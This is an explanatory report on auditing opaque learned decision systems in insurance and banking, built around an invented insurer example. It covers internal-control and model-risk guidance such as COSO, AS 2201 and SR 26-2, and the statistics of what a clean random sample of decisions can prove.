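# Auditing opaque learned decision systems: what samples, explanations, records and proofs can establish, and who is accountable

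## What is an opaque decision system, and what would it mean to audit one?

Insurers, banks, employers and public agencies use software to make many routine decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, interview an applicant or stop a benefit. Such software used to follow rules that people wrote. Much of it now relies on a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. A decision system includes the model, its inputs, the thresholds, ordinary software, human reviewers and the final action, such as a payment or a letter of refusal. The system is opaque if the people who must judge its decisions cannot determine the grounds for a decision by examining it. Those people may be a rejected applicant, a judge, the company's managers or an auditor, and a system that is opaque to one may be clear to another.

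### From a written rule to a fitted model

A programmer can write the rule "refuse claims above 5,000 without a receipt" as one line of code. When a claimant asks why the insurer refused, anyone with the code can point to that line. An auditor who has read it also knows how the rule treats every other claim, without opening any files. For example, a claim for 5,001 with no receipt fails, and one for 4,999 passes. The auditor can also see whether the rule is unjust to people who lost their receipts in a house fire.

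Now suppose the insurer replaces the rule with a model fitted to past claims. Developers collect several years of claims together with the decisions that staff took on them. They turn each claim into a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ (the amount, the age of the policy, whether there is a receipt), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's output matches the past decisions as closely as it can. In the simplest version the output is a weighted sum:

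score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The system refuses the claim if its score exceeds some threshold. The line of code that applies this rule is the same for every refusal, so it doesn't explain why a particular claim scored above the threshold. The rest of the code doesn't explain this either, because it multiplies and adds in the same way for every claim. The difference between a refused claim and a paid one comes from the fitted weights and how they combine with each claim's numbers.

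Fitting a model to data doesn't by itself make a system opaque. With a dozen inputs, a patient reader can still work out which of them pushed the score up. But in a large neural network, the sums feed into further sums, layer after layer, through millions or billions of parameters. The effect of a missing receipt then depends on the amount, the wording of the description and everything else in the file at once, and usually no single parameter stands for "no receipt".

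An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates the difficulty. An insurer decides 1,000,000 claims a year with a model bought from a vendor. The vendor is the provider, which means the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the insurer is the deployer, which means the organisation that uses it to make decisions. A claimant who objects to a refusal can appeal, and a human reviewer then reads the file. Each year the system wrongly refuses 200 claims, one in 5,000, and for simplicity we assume it gets all the others right. The 200 are all of one rare kind, an unusual combination of policy, damage and paperwork that hardly occurred among the past claims. Nobody at the insurer or the vendor knows that this kind of claim exists. If the system used written rules, somebody might have noticed the clause that caused these refusals, but a learned model contains no such clause.

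### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*. The first is secrecy, because companies conceal how their systems work to protect them from competitors or from people who would game them. The second is a lack of technical literacy, because reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the scale and form of learned computation, which optimises over many dimensions at once and does not follow the steps of human reasoning.

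Disclosure can remove secrecy. On its own, it does little for people who can't read code, though they can at least hire someone who can. It does nothing about opacity that comes from the scale and form of the computation, because specialists can't follow it either.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has come close to running an experiment on this point by publishing its ranking code at different stages. Within hours of the 2023 release, readers had found specific lines to argue about. Fortune (2023) listed labels such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed a former Facebook data scientist's reading of the ranking weights, in which a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply that drew an answer from the author counted as much as 75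 retweets. The release removed at least some of the secrecy, but readers' technical illiteracy remained an obstacle. Fortune cautioned that the labels might look nefarious to a layman.

The 2026 code offers far fewer. X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes a user's history and predicts the probability of 15 actions on each post, including liking, replying, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Such code could lack a label like "author_is_elon" and the feed could still favour Elon Musk, the platform's owner. In a January 2026 comment, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that preferences once readable in the source code are now inside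 the model, and that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That may well be right, but the code can neither confirm nor refute it, so someone would have to test how the feed behaves.

Leibniz-HBI also noted that the January release included neither the weights for ranking posts nor information about the training data. Those gaps are a matter of secrecy, and X could close them by publishing more, but the learned preferences would still be unreadable.

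Parts of X's system are still easy to understand, such as the written filters that remove duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts with muted keywords. A user who wonders why a post never appeared can get an exact answer if a filter removed it, but not if the model ranked it low. Most decision systems in business also combine written rules with a learned model, which is one reason to distinguish "model" from "system".

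### Four properties that come apart

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* criticizes discussions of audits for often turning into discussions of transparency. The confusion is understandable because the properties support one another, but a system can have any of them while lacking others.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Auditability is the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be independently tested against set standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". It depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

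A dispute over a mobile phone contract in Austria shows how these three differ. An operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment, and the case reached the EU's highest court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, so a firm could be transparent about its algorithm without explaining its decision. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data, which a firm can do while keeping the model secret. A firm that claims trade secrets must give the contested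 information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This allows independent inspection without publication.

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations, so a model cannot have it. Much of the literature on algorithms has adopted the definition Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens replies that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He deliberately defines "consequences"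 loosely enough to include the influence of an ombudsman who cannot order anything but often secures redress.

Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. Keeping records is not enough either. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies the definition to algorithmic systems, treats records as supporting accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum. The invented insurer could store every score it computed without being accountable to anyone.

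An insurer can also be held accountable for a model it cannot explain. Suppose an ombudsman takes up one of the 200 refusals and asks the insurer to justify it. The insurer cannot say why the model scored the claim as it did, but it may still have to answer for why it bought the model, how it tested it, and what it did when claimants complained. Being unable to explain the model does not excuse the insurer, because a forum examines the actor's conduct.

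Evidence that a system is biased, even with a clear explanation from its operator, may not be enough to end the bias, as an old airline case shows. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from the search results and compiled data on the pattern. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, American's president more or less replied that of course the system was biased, since that was the reason for building it. The practice ended because the Board had the power to ban it and eventually did.

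### What makes a test an audit

In this report, an audit is a test of a claim against a criterion by someone independent of those who make the claim. Usage varies considerably. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an AI audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" attached to a system. That definition does not mention independence. In the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa, who co-wrote a new book on the subject, uses the term more narrowly to mean probing a system from outside and drawing inferences from its outputs, typically without the company's cooperation. Financial auditors have a much easier task because the company they audit must give them its data.

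Independence comes in degrees. The international standards body ISO lists it among the principles of auditing in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), but the guidelines concentrate on audits that an organisation conducts on itself or its suppliers, which would include the insurer checking its vendor. Diakopoulos would rather call a product team's examination of its own product an evaluation or an assurance exercise than an audit. Much of the published work on AI audits is vague about independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of proposed and actual audits, found that over half of the documents it covered specified no explicit auditor role.

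The criterion deserves as much scrutiny as the auditor. No evidence could disprove "Our model decides claims fairly," but evidence could disprove "The system decides at most one claim in 1,000 wrongly," provided that someone defines "wrongly." To judge whether decisions are wrong, the auditor needs reference answers, which are correct outcomes established independently of the system, perhaps by an experienced claims handler who reads the full file without seeing the system's decision. The deviation rate is the share of items decided wrongly.

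The invented insurer's system has a deviation rate of 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02 per cent, which is well within the limit of one in 1,000. The same system, making the same decisions, fails if the criterion is that it must not systematically refuse any recognisable kind of valid claim. Both verdicts are correct, so an audit report that doesn't state its criterion is nearly worthless. AI auditing has no settled criteria that readers could assume instead. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities.

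### One decision, the model, or the organisation

Audits also differ in what they examine, which can be as little as one decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a funding agency that uses a model to score proposals before a human panel decides, and keeps both the model and the scoring rubric confidential. The proposed design gives an independent body technical evidence to verify that a specific evaluation ran as the agency claims. A rejected applicant who suspects that the agency used a different model or skipped the procedure could get an answer on appeal. Proof that the evaluation ran correctly would not show whether the score was sensible.

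An audit of the model looks for patterns across many outputs, which checking a single answer cannot reveal. According to the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa's group compiled reference answers on abortion law across the United States and compared thousands of chatbot responses with them. The group needed only black-box access, meaning permission to submit inputs and see outputs. Average accuracy across the 50 states was about 78 per cent, but that average hid a range from 44 per cent in North Dakota to 99 per cent in Vermont. Accuracy was lower where the law was more restrictive.

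The third possible object is the organisation around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, proposes outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, by auditors who can define their own criteria rather than only validate the company's. At an insurer, auditors would ask about controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors or detect them in time. They would ask whether anyone tests a new version of the model before it goes live, who chose the threshold, and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to overturn a refusal.

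A good audit result for one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. Suppose an auditor takes one of the 200 wrongful refusals and confirms that the right version of the vendor's model processed the right data and returned a score above the threshold. The decision followed the correct procedure, but the refusal was still wrong. If the vendor commissions an audit of the model and it does well on a broad set of test claims, that result doesn't cover the threshold the insurer chose or how the insurer's own software fills in missing fields. The organisation may also look sound, with test reports on file and a conscientious reviewer, but the reviewer sees only the claimants who appeal. If ten of the 200 appeal in a year and the reviewer corrects all ten refusals, the insurer's files will show ten corrected mistakes and a working appeals process, while the other 190 people go unpaid.

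## Which assumptions of company controls does a learned model break?

The invented insurer had controls long before it had a model. A second person approved large payments, the IT department kept claims staff from altering the software, and auditors checked every year that both controls were still in place. Companies can apply the same controls to learned models, and many of the controls still work. But some depend on facts about people and written programs that don't hold for a learned model.

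### How one test can cover a year of transactions

Auditors can't recheck everything a company did in a year, so they look for evidence that the company's own procedures would have prevented or caught serious errors. The best-known framework for these procedures comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is funded by five American accounting and auditing associations. The framework has five components, and COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) keeps all of them. The control environment covers who is responsible for what, and whether the board takes errors seriously. Risk assessment means working out in advance what could go wrong, such as staff paying invented claims. Control activities are the checks themselves, such as a second approval for any payment above 10,000. Information and communication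 covers whether the people doing the checks have accurate records and can report problems. Monitoring means finding out whether the checks are still done and still work.

Many companies divide this work into three lines of defence. Claims managers, the first line, make the decisions and operate the checks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set limits and question what the managers do. Internal auditors, the third line, examine the other two and report to the board. External auditors come from a different firm.

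Two techniques recur throughout. Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a transaction alone. The clerk who adds a repair shop to the payment system cannot also approve payments to it, so a theft needs an accomplice. Re-performance means repeating a control's work from the original documents and comparing the results.

Software also needs protections that auditors call general IT controls. These govern who can get into a program (access), who can alter it (program change) and whether it runs when and as it should (operations). They let an auditor draw a broad conclusion from a single test. Suppose the insurer's software blocks any payment above 10,000 that lacks a second approval. An auditor submits a payment of 12,000 without one, and the software blocks it. On its own, this is evidence about one payment. But if nobody could alter the program without permission, nobody altered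 it, and it ran every day, then because it applies a written rule, the auditor can conclude that it blocked every other payment above 10,000 that lacked a second approval.

### The audit rule for controls that have not changed

*AS 2201* is the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Paragraph B28 is based on the premise that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. An auditor may therefore test such a control once, treat the result as a baseline, and in later years confirm only that the control hasn't changed. The standard calls this benchmarking.

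Paragraph B29 sets two conditions. General IT controls must work and the auditor must keep testing them, and the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the baseline. The paragraphs after it list factors to weigh, such as the tables a control draws on and when programmers last compiled the code into runnable software. The insurer's payment rule and its claims model give different results when assessed against these factors.

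| What the auditor checks | Payment rule | Learned claims model |
|---|---|---|
| General IT controls work (B29) | Testable | Testable, but they must also cover parameters, training data and thresholds |
| The control has not changed (B29) | Compare program versions | Easy if the insurer holds a frozen model, hard if the vendor hosts it, false if someone has retrained it |
| Tables, data and parameters are intact (B30) | A person can read each entry and check it | A person can confirm that the parameters are the same, but not that they are right |
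| The control matches a defined program (B31) | One identifiable clause | The same code handles every claim, and the parameters make the difference |
| The application is stable (B31) | Changes are few | Depends on how often someone retrains it |
| Compilation dates are reliable (B31) | A new date reveals a new program | New parameters can go live without anyone recompiling |
| Business conditions still suit the control (B33) | Someone can list the conditions | Nobody ever wrote them down |

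One could reasonably read AS 2201 as allowing benchmarking for a frozen model. If the insurer holds the parameter file, the auditor can compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit in the file changes, and compare it with last year's. A matching hash is stronger evidence than a compilation date that the model has not changed.

A baseline test result that is carried forward still covers only what was originally tested. The test of the payment rule covered all payments above 10,000, because the same clause applies to them all, but the test of the model covered only the claims that the auditor tried. If none of them was of the rare kind, the test did not show that the model refuses such claims, and it will keep refusing them while its file is unchanged.

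A vendor that hosts a model can replace it, and the customer may not notice. This undermines a reassurance in paragraph B32 of AS 2201, which says benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor gives customers no access to the source code. Denying customers access doesn't stop the vendor from changing a model it hosts. Under AS 2201's separate provisions for outside service providers, an auditor can obtain a report from the provider's own auditor, test the provider's controls, or test the company's checks on the provider, such as re-performing selected items. If the report is old, the auditor should ask the company's managers what has changed since, but they can pass on only the changes that the vendor disclosed or that somebody spotted.

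Paragraph B33 gives an example of a control that fails even though nobody has changed it. Its designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, so it stops working when staff begin to post negative ones. An auditor who knows of this assumption can watch for negative amounts. A model fitted to past claims also depends on many regularities, such as the absence of the rare kind of claim, but no designer chose them and no document lists them.

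AS 2201 does not require financial auditors to test controls whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. If the average claim is worth 2,000, the insurer handles about 2 billion in claims a year and underpays the 200 claimants by a total of 400,000, or 0.02 per cent of that amount. An auditor could ignore that error and still comply with the standard. A clean opinion on financial controls is therefore very weak evidence that an insurer treats its claimants correctly.

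### Finding no errors

Under paragraph B9 of the standard, auditors must test a control directly. They can't conclude that a company's controls work just because they checked thousands of figures without finding a mistake. For example, a warehouse with a broken lock can go a year without a theft, and auditors who count the stock will then find nothing missing. That result may still affect how much testing they think the lock needs.

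A year with few successful appeals therefore doesn't show that the insurer's reviewer is careful or that its model is sound. But B9 is difficult to apply to the model itself. An auditor can test a written rule directly by reading it, and a manager's approval by asking what the manager looked at before signing. Testing a learned model directly mostly means giving it claims and checking its outputs, which is the same as searching for errors. Unless the auditor can learn something from the model's internals, examining the control is largely the same as examining its results.

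The standard's two categories of deficiency have a similar problem. A control is deficient in operation if it doesn't run as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so. It is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when run as designed. The insurer's model runs without error, applying the same parameters to the 200 claims as to the other 999,800. The fault must therefore be one of design, but nobody designed the model to refuse this kind of claim, and an auditor could not find the refusal in any design document.

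### Four assumptions that fail

Auditors of ordinary software assume that the same input gives the same output. Conventional scoring models usually meet this assumption as long as their parameters stay fixed. Generative AI often doesn't, because it typically picks each next piece of text partly at random. Given the same claim twice, it can recommend payment the first time and refusal the second. If it goes wrong on a particular claim one time in ten, a single test of that claim has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

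Auditors rely on a control to treat similar inputs similarly, as well as to be repeatable. Similar treatment may matter more, although repeatability gets most of the attention. The payment rule handles 12,000 and 50,000 identically because both exceed 10,000, so an auditor who tests one such payment can extend the result to the others. A learned model can be perfectly repeatable and still put two claims on opposite sides of the threshold when an experienced handler would see no relevant difference between them. If it does, the auditor can't extend results from the tested claims to similar ones, and a single test is much less valuable.

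Company controls also assume that behaviour can be traced to a defined program. Auditors decide what to test by finding the points where the program branches, then try each branch. The scoring code in a learned model may have no branches, so a single claim runs every line. Code coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, then reaches 100 per cent after one test and gives the auditor almost no information. Losing a defined program also affects separation of duties. Suppose one clerk used to read the repair bill, a second matched it to the policy and a third approved the payment. If one model now does all three tasks, a single misreading can pass through every stage, even though the company's diagram still shows three separate checks.

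A change log can be complete without showing which decisions a change will affect. An entry for a written rule might read "raise the receipt limit from 5,000 to 6,000". Anyone can work out that this affects claims between the two amounts that come without a receipt. An entry for a model might read "replace version 4.1 with version 4.2, trained on one more year of claims". A manager can approve that change, and sign and date the entry, without anybody knowing which claims will now come out differently. The insurer could run both versions on last year's claims and read the cases on which they disagree. This is a good control and probably takes little work, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the rare claims hardly occur in the new training data either, both versions will keep refusing them.

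Finally, company controls tend to assume that errors are small and independent. A second check works because the second person is unlikely to make the same mistakes. If a handler makes 200 scattered mistakes, a colleague who overlooks one in ten will leave about 20. If a model makes 200 mistakes, running it again will leave all of them, because this confirms only that the computer did the calculation. Re-performance requires a reference answer from someone who has read the file. The mistakes can also stay below approval limits based on size. If each one is a wrongly refused claim of 2,000, none reaches the 10,000 that triggers a second approval, though together they add up to 400,000.

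### What COSO changed for generative AI

COSO's February 2026 guidance covers only generative AI, though COSO notes that the principles often apply to other kinds of AI. An earlier COSO publication dealt with software robots that follow fixed rules. The new guidance starts from the premise that generative AI is "probabilistic, not deterministic" and can be confidently wrong, so controls should treat its outputs as claims to validate rather than as facts.

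Validation costs money, and an insurer whose staff had to confirm every output would have little reason to use the model. COSO asks for human involvement in proportion to the risk, ranging from full re-performance to checks on a sample of exceptions. The evidence a company must keep depends on whether it relies on the output. If AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the matches after seeing only the AI's output, the company relies on the AI. It must then keep the same kind of evidence as for any other financial control, including the prompt, configuration and model version. If an employee redoes all or some of the matching, the company doesn't rely on the AI in COSO's sense and may need less evidence.

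COSO also suggests sending outputs to a human when the model's confidence is low. This helps with low-confidence claims but misses those the model gets wrong with high confidence, and the insurer has no assurance that the model's confidence was low on its 200. Reviewers may also make mistakes on the cases that reach them.

The guidance broadens the definition of a program change. A prompt, the written instruction given to a generative model, can alter decisions as much as a line of code can, and an employee can edit it in seconds. COSO wants companies to govern prompts, links to document stores and similar settings as they govern software, with version histories, approvals and a way to reverse changes. People who can change the settings should not also approve the outputs. For important uses, COSO recommends a "bill of materials" detailed enough for an investigation, with logs of prompts,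 outputs, model versions and parameters. An auditor could use these records to establish which configuration produced a refusal, but not whether the refusal was right.

COSO's biggest departure from traditional controls is in what counts as failure. A payment rule has failed if it lets an unapproved payment through. For generative AI, COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on tolerance ranges, with acceptable levels of error, bias, data leakage and other qualities set in advance. This is more realistic than demanding perfection, but an average within tolerance can conceal a group that the system treats badly. In one of COSO's cases, a tool that extracted termination clauses from contracts was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The legal team could set a separate tolerance for faxes because they are easy to recognize, but the insurer can't set one for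 a kind of claim that nobody has identified.

In another case, "The Vanishing Accrual", a corporate accounting team used generative AI to record expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the model missed the change and failed to record that supplier's monthly expense. Staff discovered the gap when they compared the month's totals with what they expected. The error delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team added alerts for changed patterns, a review of the model's logic at each close, and an immediate human investigation of any variance above set limits.

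No change log would have predicted this failure, because it was the supplier that changed. The control that worked was an old-fashioned comparison of totals, and it worked because one missing expense was large enough to show. The insurer's refusals are not. Suppose it normally pays 900,000 of its 1,000,000 claims. Even if the claims were independent and nothing but chance varied from year to year, the number of payments would fluctuate with a standard deviation of

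√(1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 300

A shortfall of 200 is well within that noise, and since it recurs every year, the expected total already includes it.

### What bank supervisors mean by validation

Banks have an additional layer of control because American supervisors have long treated statistical models as a risk in their own right. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It described validation as verifying that a model performs as expected, in line with its design objectives and business uses. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists the three core elements of validation as conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), ongoing monitoring (whether the model keeps working as conditions change) and outcomes analysis (whether its estimates match what later happens). SR 11-7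 also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Validation still means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations, and the three elements remain, but the guidance is otherwise looser. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, changes to the model and the available data. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring until then. The guidance also clarifies, helpfully for learned models, that a bank can use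 interpretability measures or compare the model with others where examining the theory behind it is impractical.

The new guidance also has less reach. SR 11-7 applied to supervised banks of any size, as Management Solutions (2026), another consultancy, points out. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management.

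Even a bank that follows the guidance fully would struggle to find wrongful refusals. Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An insurer using the same method would have the same problem, since it learns nothing more about a refused claim unless the claimant appeals. In the invented example, 190 of the 200 claimants never appeal.

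SR 26-2 does not count software that follows fixed rules as a "model", which matters little because auditors have general IT controls and benchmarking for such software. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human input) because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly changing. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends refusals. The agencies leave it to each bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

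To address this gap, the agencies' April bulletin promised a request for information (a public call for comments) "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Protiviti still described it as a commitment in June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. Also in June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

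In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly about generative and agentic systems. It calls them "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the authority they have and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. By that measure, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the OCC recognizes several of the broken assumptions. Banks may adapt validation to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor continuously updates, and they may monitor rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The insurer's 200 refusals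 would be such an event. However, the framework creates no new expectations for banks and doesn't apply to insurers.

### Human staff are opaque too

A learned model may be no more opaque than the person it replaces. A claims handler may make up a reason after the decision, conceal the real one, or not know it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about discrimination. Courts have great difficulty establishing whether an employer rejected someone because of race or sex, since the evidence is in the employer's head. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the data and the objective that its builders chose, and they can run it again on altered inputs. If changing one detail turns a refusal into an acceptance, that detail mattered in that case. A manager can't decide last year's application again with one detail changed and no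 memory of the first decision. Kleinberg and colleagues add that these advantages depend on rules that make the data and the algorithm available for inspection.

This argument is strong, but it applies to the insurer only once someone suspects that one of the 200 refusals was wrong. Engineers can then vary that claim's file until they find the combination that the model reacts to, and the insurer can search the archive for similar claims, pay the claimants and correct the system. With fifty human handlers, it would have to reconstruct each decision separately and then retrain the staff. The insurer has no such suspicion, however, so it doesn't know which file to start from when re-running the model.

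Human handlers are more likely to provide it, because they disagree. Suppose fifty of them share the million claims, and each of the 200 rare ones has an even chance of refusal, independently of the others. On average they refuse 100, give or take about 7, so the insurer's files contain roughly 100 refusals and 100 payments for nearly identical claims. A supervisor, a lawyer or two neighbours comparing letters could notice the contradiction. Suppose instead that a model decides the claims, and that it has an even chance of having learned the wrong pattern. The expected number of refusals is again 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 200. If it is 200, comparing the files will reveal no contradiction, and the refusals may well look like company policy.

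Human handlers' errors are correlated too, though seldom perfectly, because handlers read the same manual, answer to the same managers and often share the same prejudices. A company can reduce that correlation by rotating staff or hiring from elsewhere, whereas a second copy of a model makes the same errors as the first. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, which could restore some of the lost disagreement, depending on how independent the models are. SR 26-2 warns that reliance on common data, assumptions or methods can impair several models at once. Two models fitted to the same past claims, which included hardly any of the rare kind, could easily refuse the same 200 people.

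## What does a clean random sample of decisions prove?

A more direct way to look for the insurer's mistakes is to have people decide some of the claims again. An auditor draws files at random from last year's million, has an experienced handler give a reference answer for each, and counts the disagreements. If the auditor draws 60 files and finds no disagreements, that is good evidence that the system isn't wrong very often, but almost no evidence about the 200 refusals.

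### How auditors choose a sample size

Auditors who test a control by sampling under the PCAOB's *AS 2315* first set a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. They also estimate the rate they expect to find, often from last year's results. Then they decide how much sampling risk to accept, which is the risk that the sample differs enough from the whole to mislead them. Trusting a control that fails more often than the tolerable rate is the dangerous mistake, since distrusting a sound control only creates extra work. Non-sampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, such as overlooking an error in a file they have read, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

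The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less when an auditor relies heavily on a control and won't test it in other ways, and 10% or more when the auditor has other evidence. In its example, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% may rely on the control after finding no deviations in 60 items, but might not be able to after finding two or more.

The sample must be larger when the expected deviation rate is closer to the tolerable rate, because the two are harder to tell apart. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, gives a sample of 59 items for a tolerable rate of 5%, a 5% risk of trusting a bad control and no expected deviations. The sample rises to 93 items if the auditor expects a deviation rate of 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%.

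Auditors mostly plan their samples expecting to find no deviations. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of sampling experts at six large firms, including the Big Four. The five firms that gave figures typically expected none, set tolerable deviation rates between 5% and 10%, and mostly wanted 90% to 95% confidence. Those inputs give samples of 22 to 59 items.

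Samples this small are easier to defend in a financial audit, where the auditor combines the test of a control with many other pieces of evidence. The PCAOB also points out that a deviation from a control is not necessarily an error in the accounts, since a payment that lacks the required signature may still be proper. A wrongful refusal, however, is itself a harm. Applying the 5% tolerable rate to the insurer's model would mean accepting up to 50,000 wrong decisions a year.

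### The upper limit after n clean checks

Let p be the share of all decisions that are wrong. A file drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n files are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

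If a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate p is roughly 3/n. At any rate above the limit, more than 95% of samples of that size would contain at least one error. The approximation follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of an error-free sample, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

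| Files checked, all correct | Upper limit | Shortcut 3/n | Wrong decisions still possible among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | about 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | about 48,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 100 |

Sixty clean files can't exclude the possibility that as many as 48,700 decisions were wrong, but this limit is not an estimate of how many were. The "95%" means that an auditor who used the method on many systems would set the limit too low at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being under the limit.

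One wrong decision in a sample of 60 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 4.9% to 7.7%, so the auditor can no longer show that the rate is below 5%. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed may then double the sample and accept the control if they find no more deviations. A third usually doesn't extend the sample, because it expects to find more.

### Why the number of claims hardly matters

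The formula does not include the total number of decisions. When an auditor draws a file at random, the chance of picking a wrong decision is the share of wrong decisions, whether the insurer decided 10,000 claims or 100 million. The total matters only when the sample covers a large part of it. For a tolerable rate of 5%, an expected rate of 1% and a 5% risk, AICPA gives a sample size of 45 for a population of 50, 90 for a population of 1,000, and 93 for populations of both 5,000 and 100,000.

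Random sampling lets a small audit office establish an upper limit on a giant insurer's error rate for what it would cost to audit a local one. The office doesn't need to understand the model, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the insurer decides claims. The auditor needs a complete list of decisions, a random draw from it, and someone who can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

The limit is on the error rate, though, and the same rate harms more people at a larger insurer. An error rate of 4.9% would mean about 490 wrong decisions at an insurer with 10,000 claims and about 49,000 at the invented insurer.

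### Sixty files and 200 refusals

With a deviation rate of 0.02%, the chance that 60 random files include at least one of the 200 wrongful refusals is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2%

If the insurer commissioned such an audit every year and the fault persisted, it would take about 84 years on average to find the first affected file. A sample of 10,000 files would have about an 87% chance of including at least one, and would include two on average. At half an hour per file, reviewing that sample would take handlers 5,000 hours. Sampling only refused claims, which are a tenth of the total, would improve the odds roughly tenfold, and more targeted tests may improve them further.

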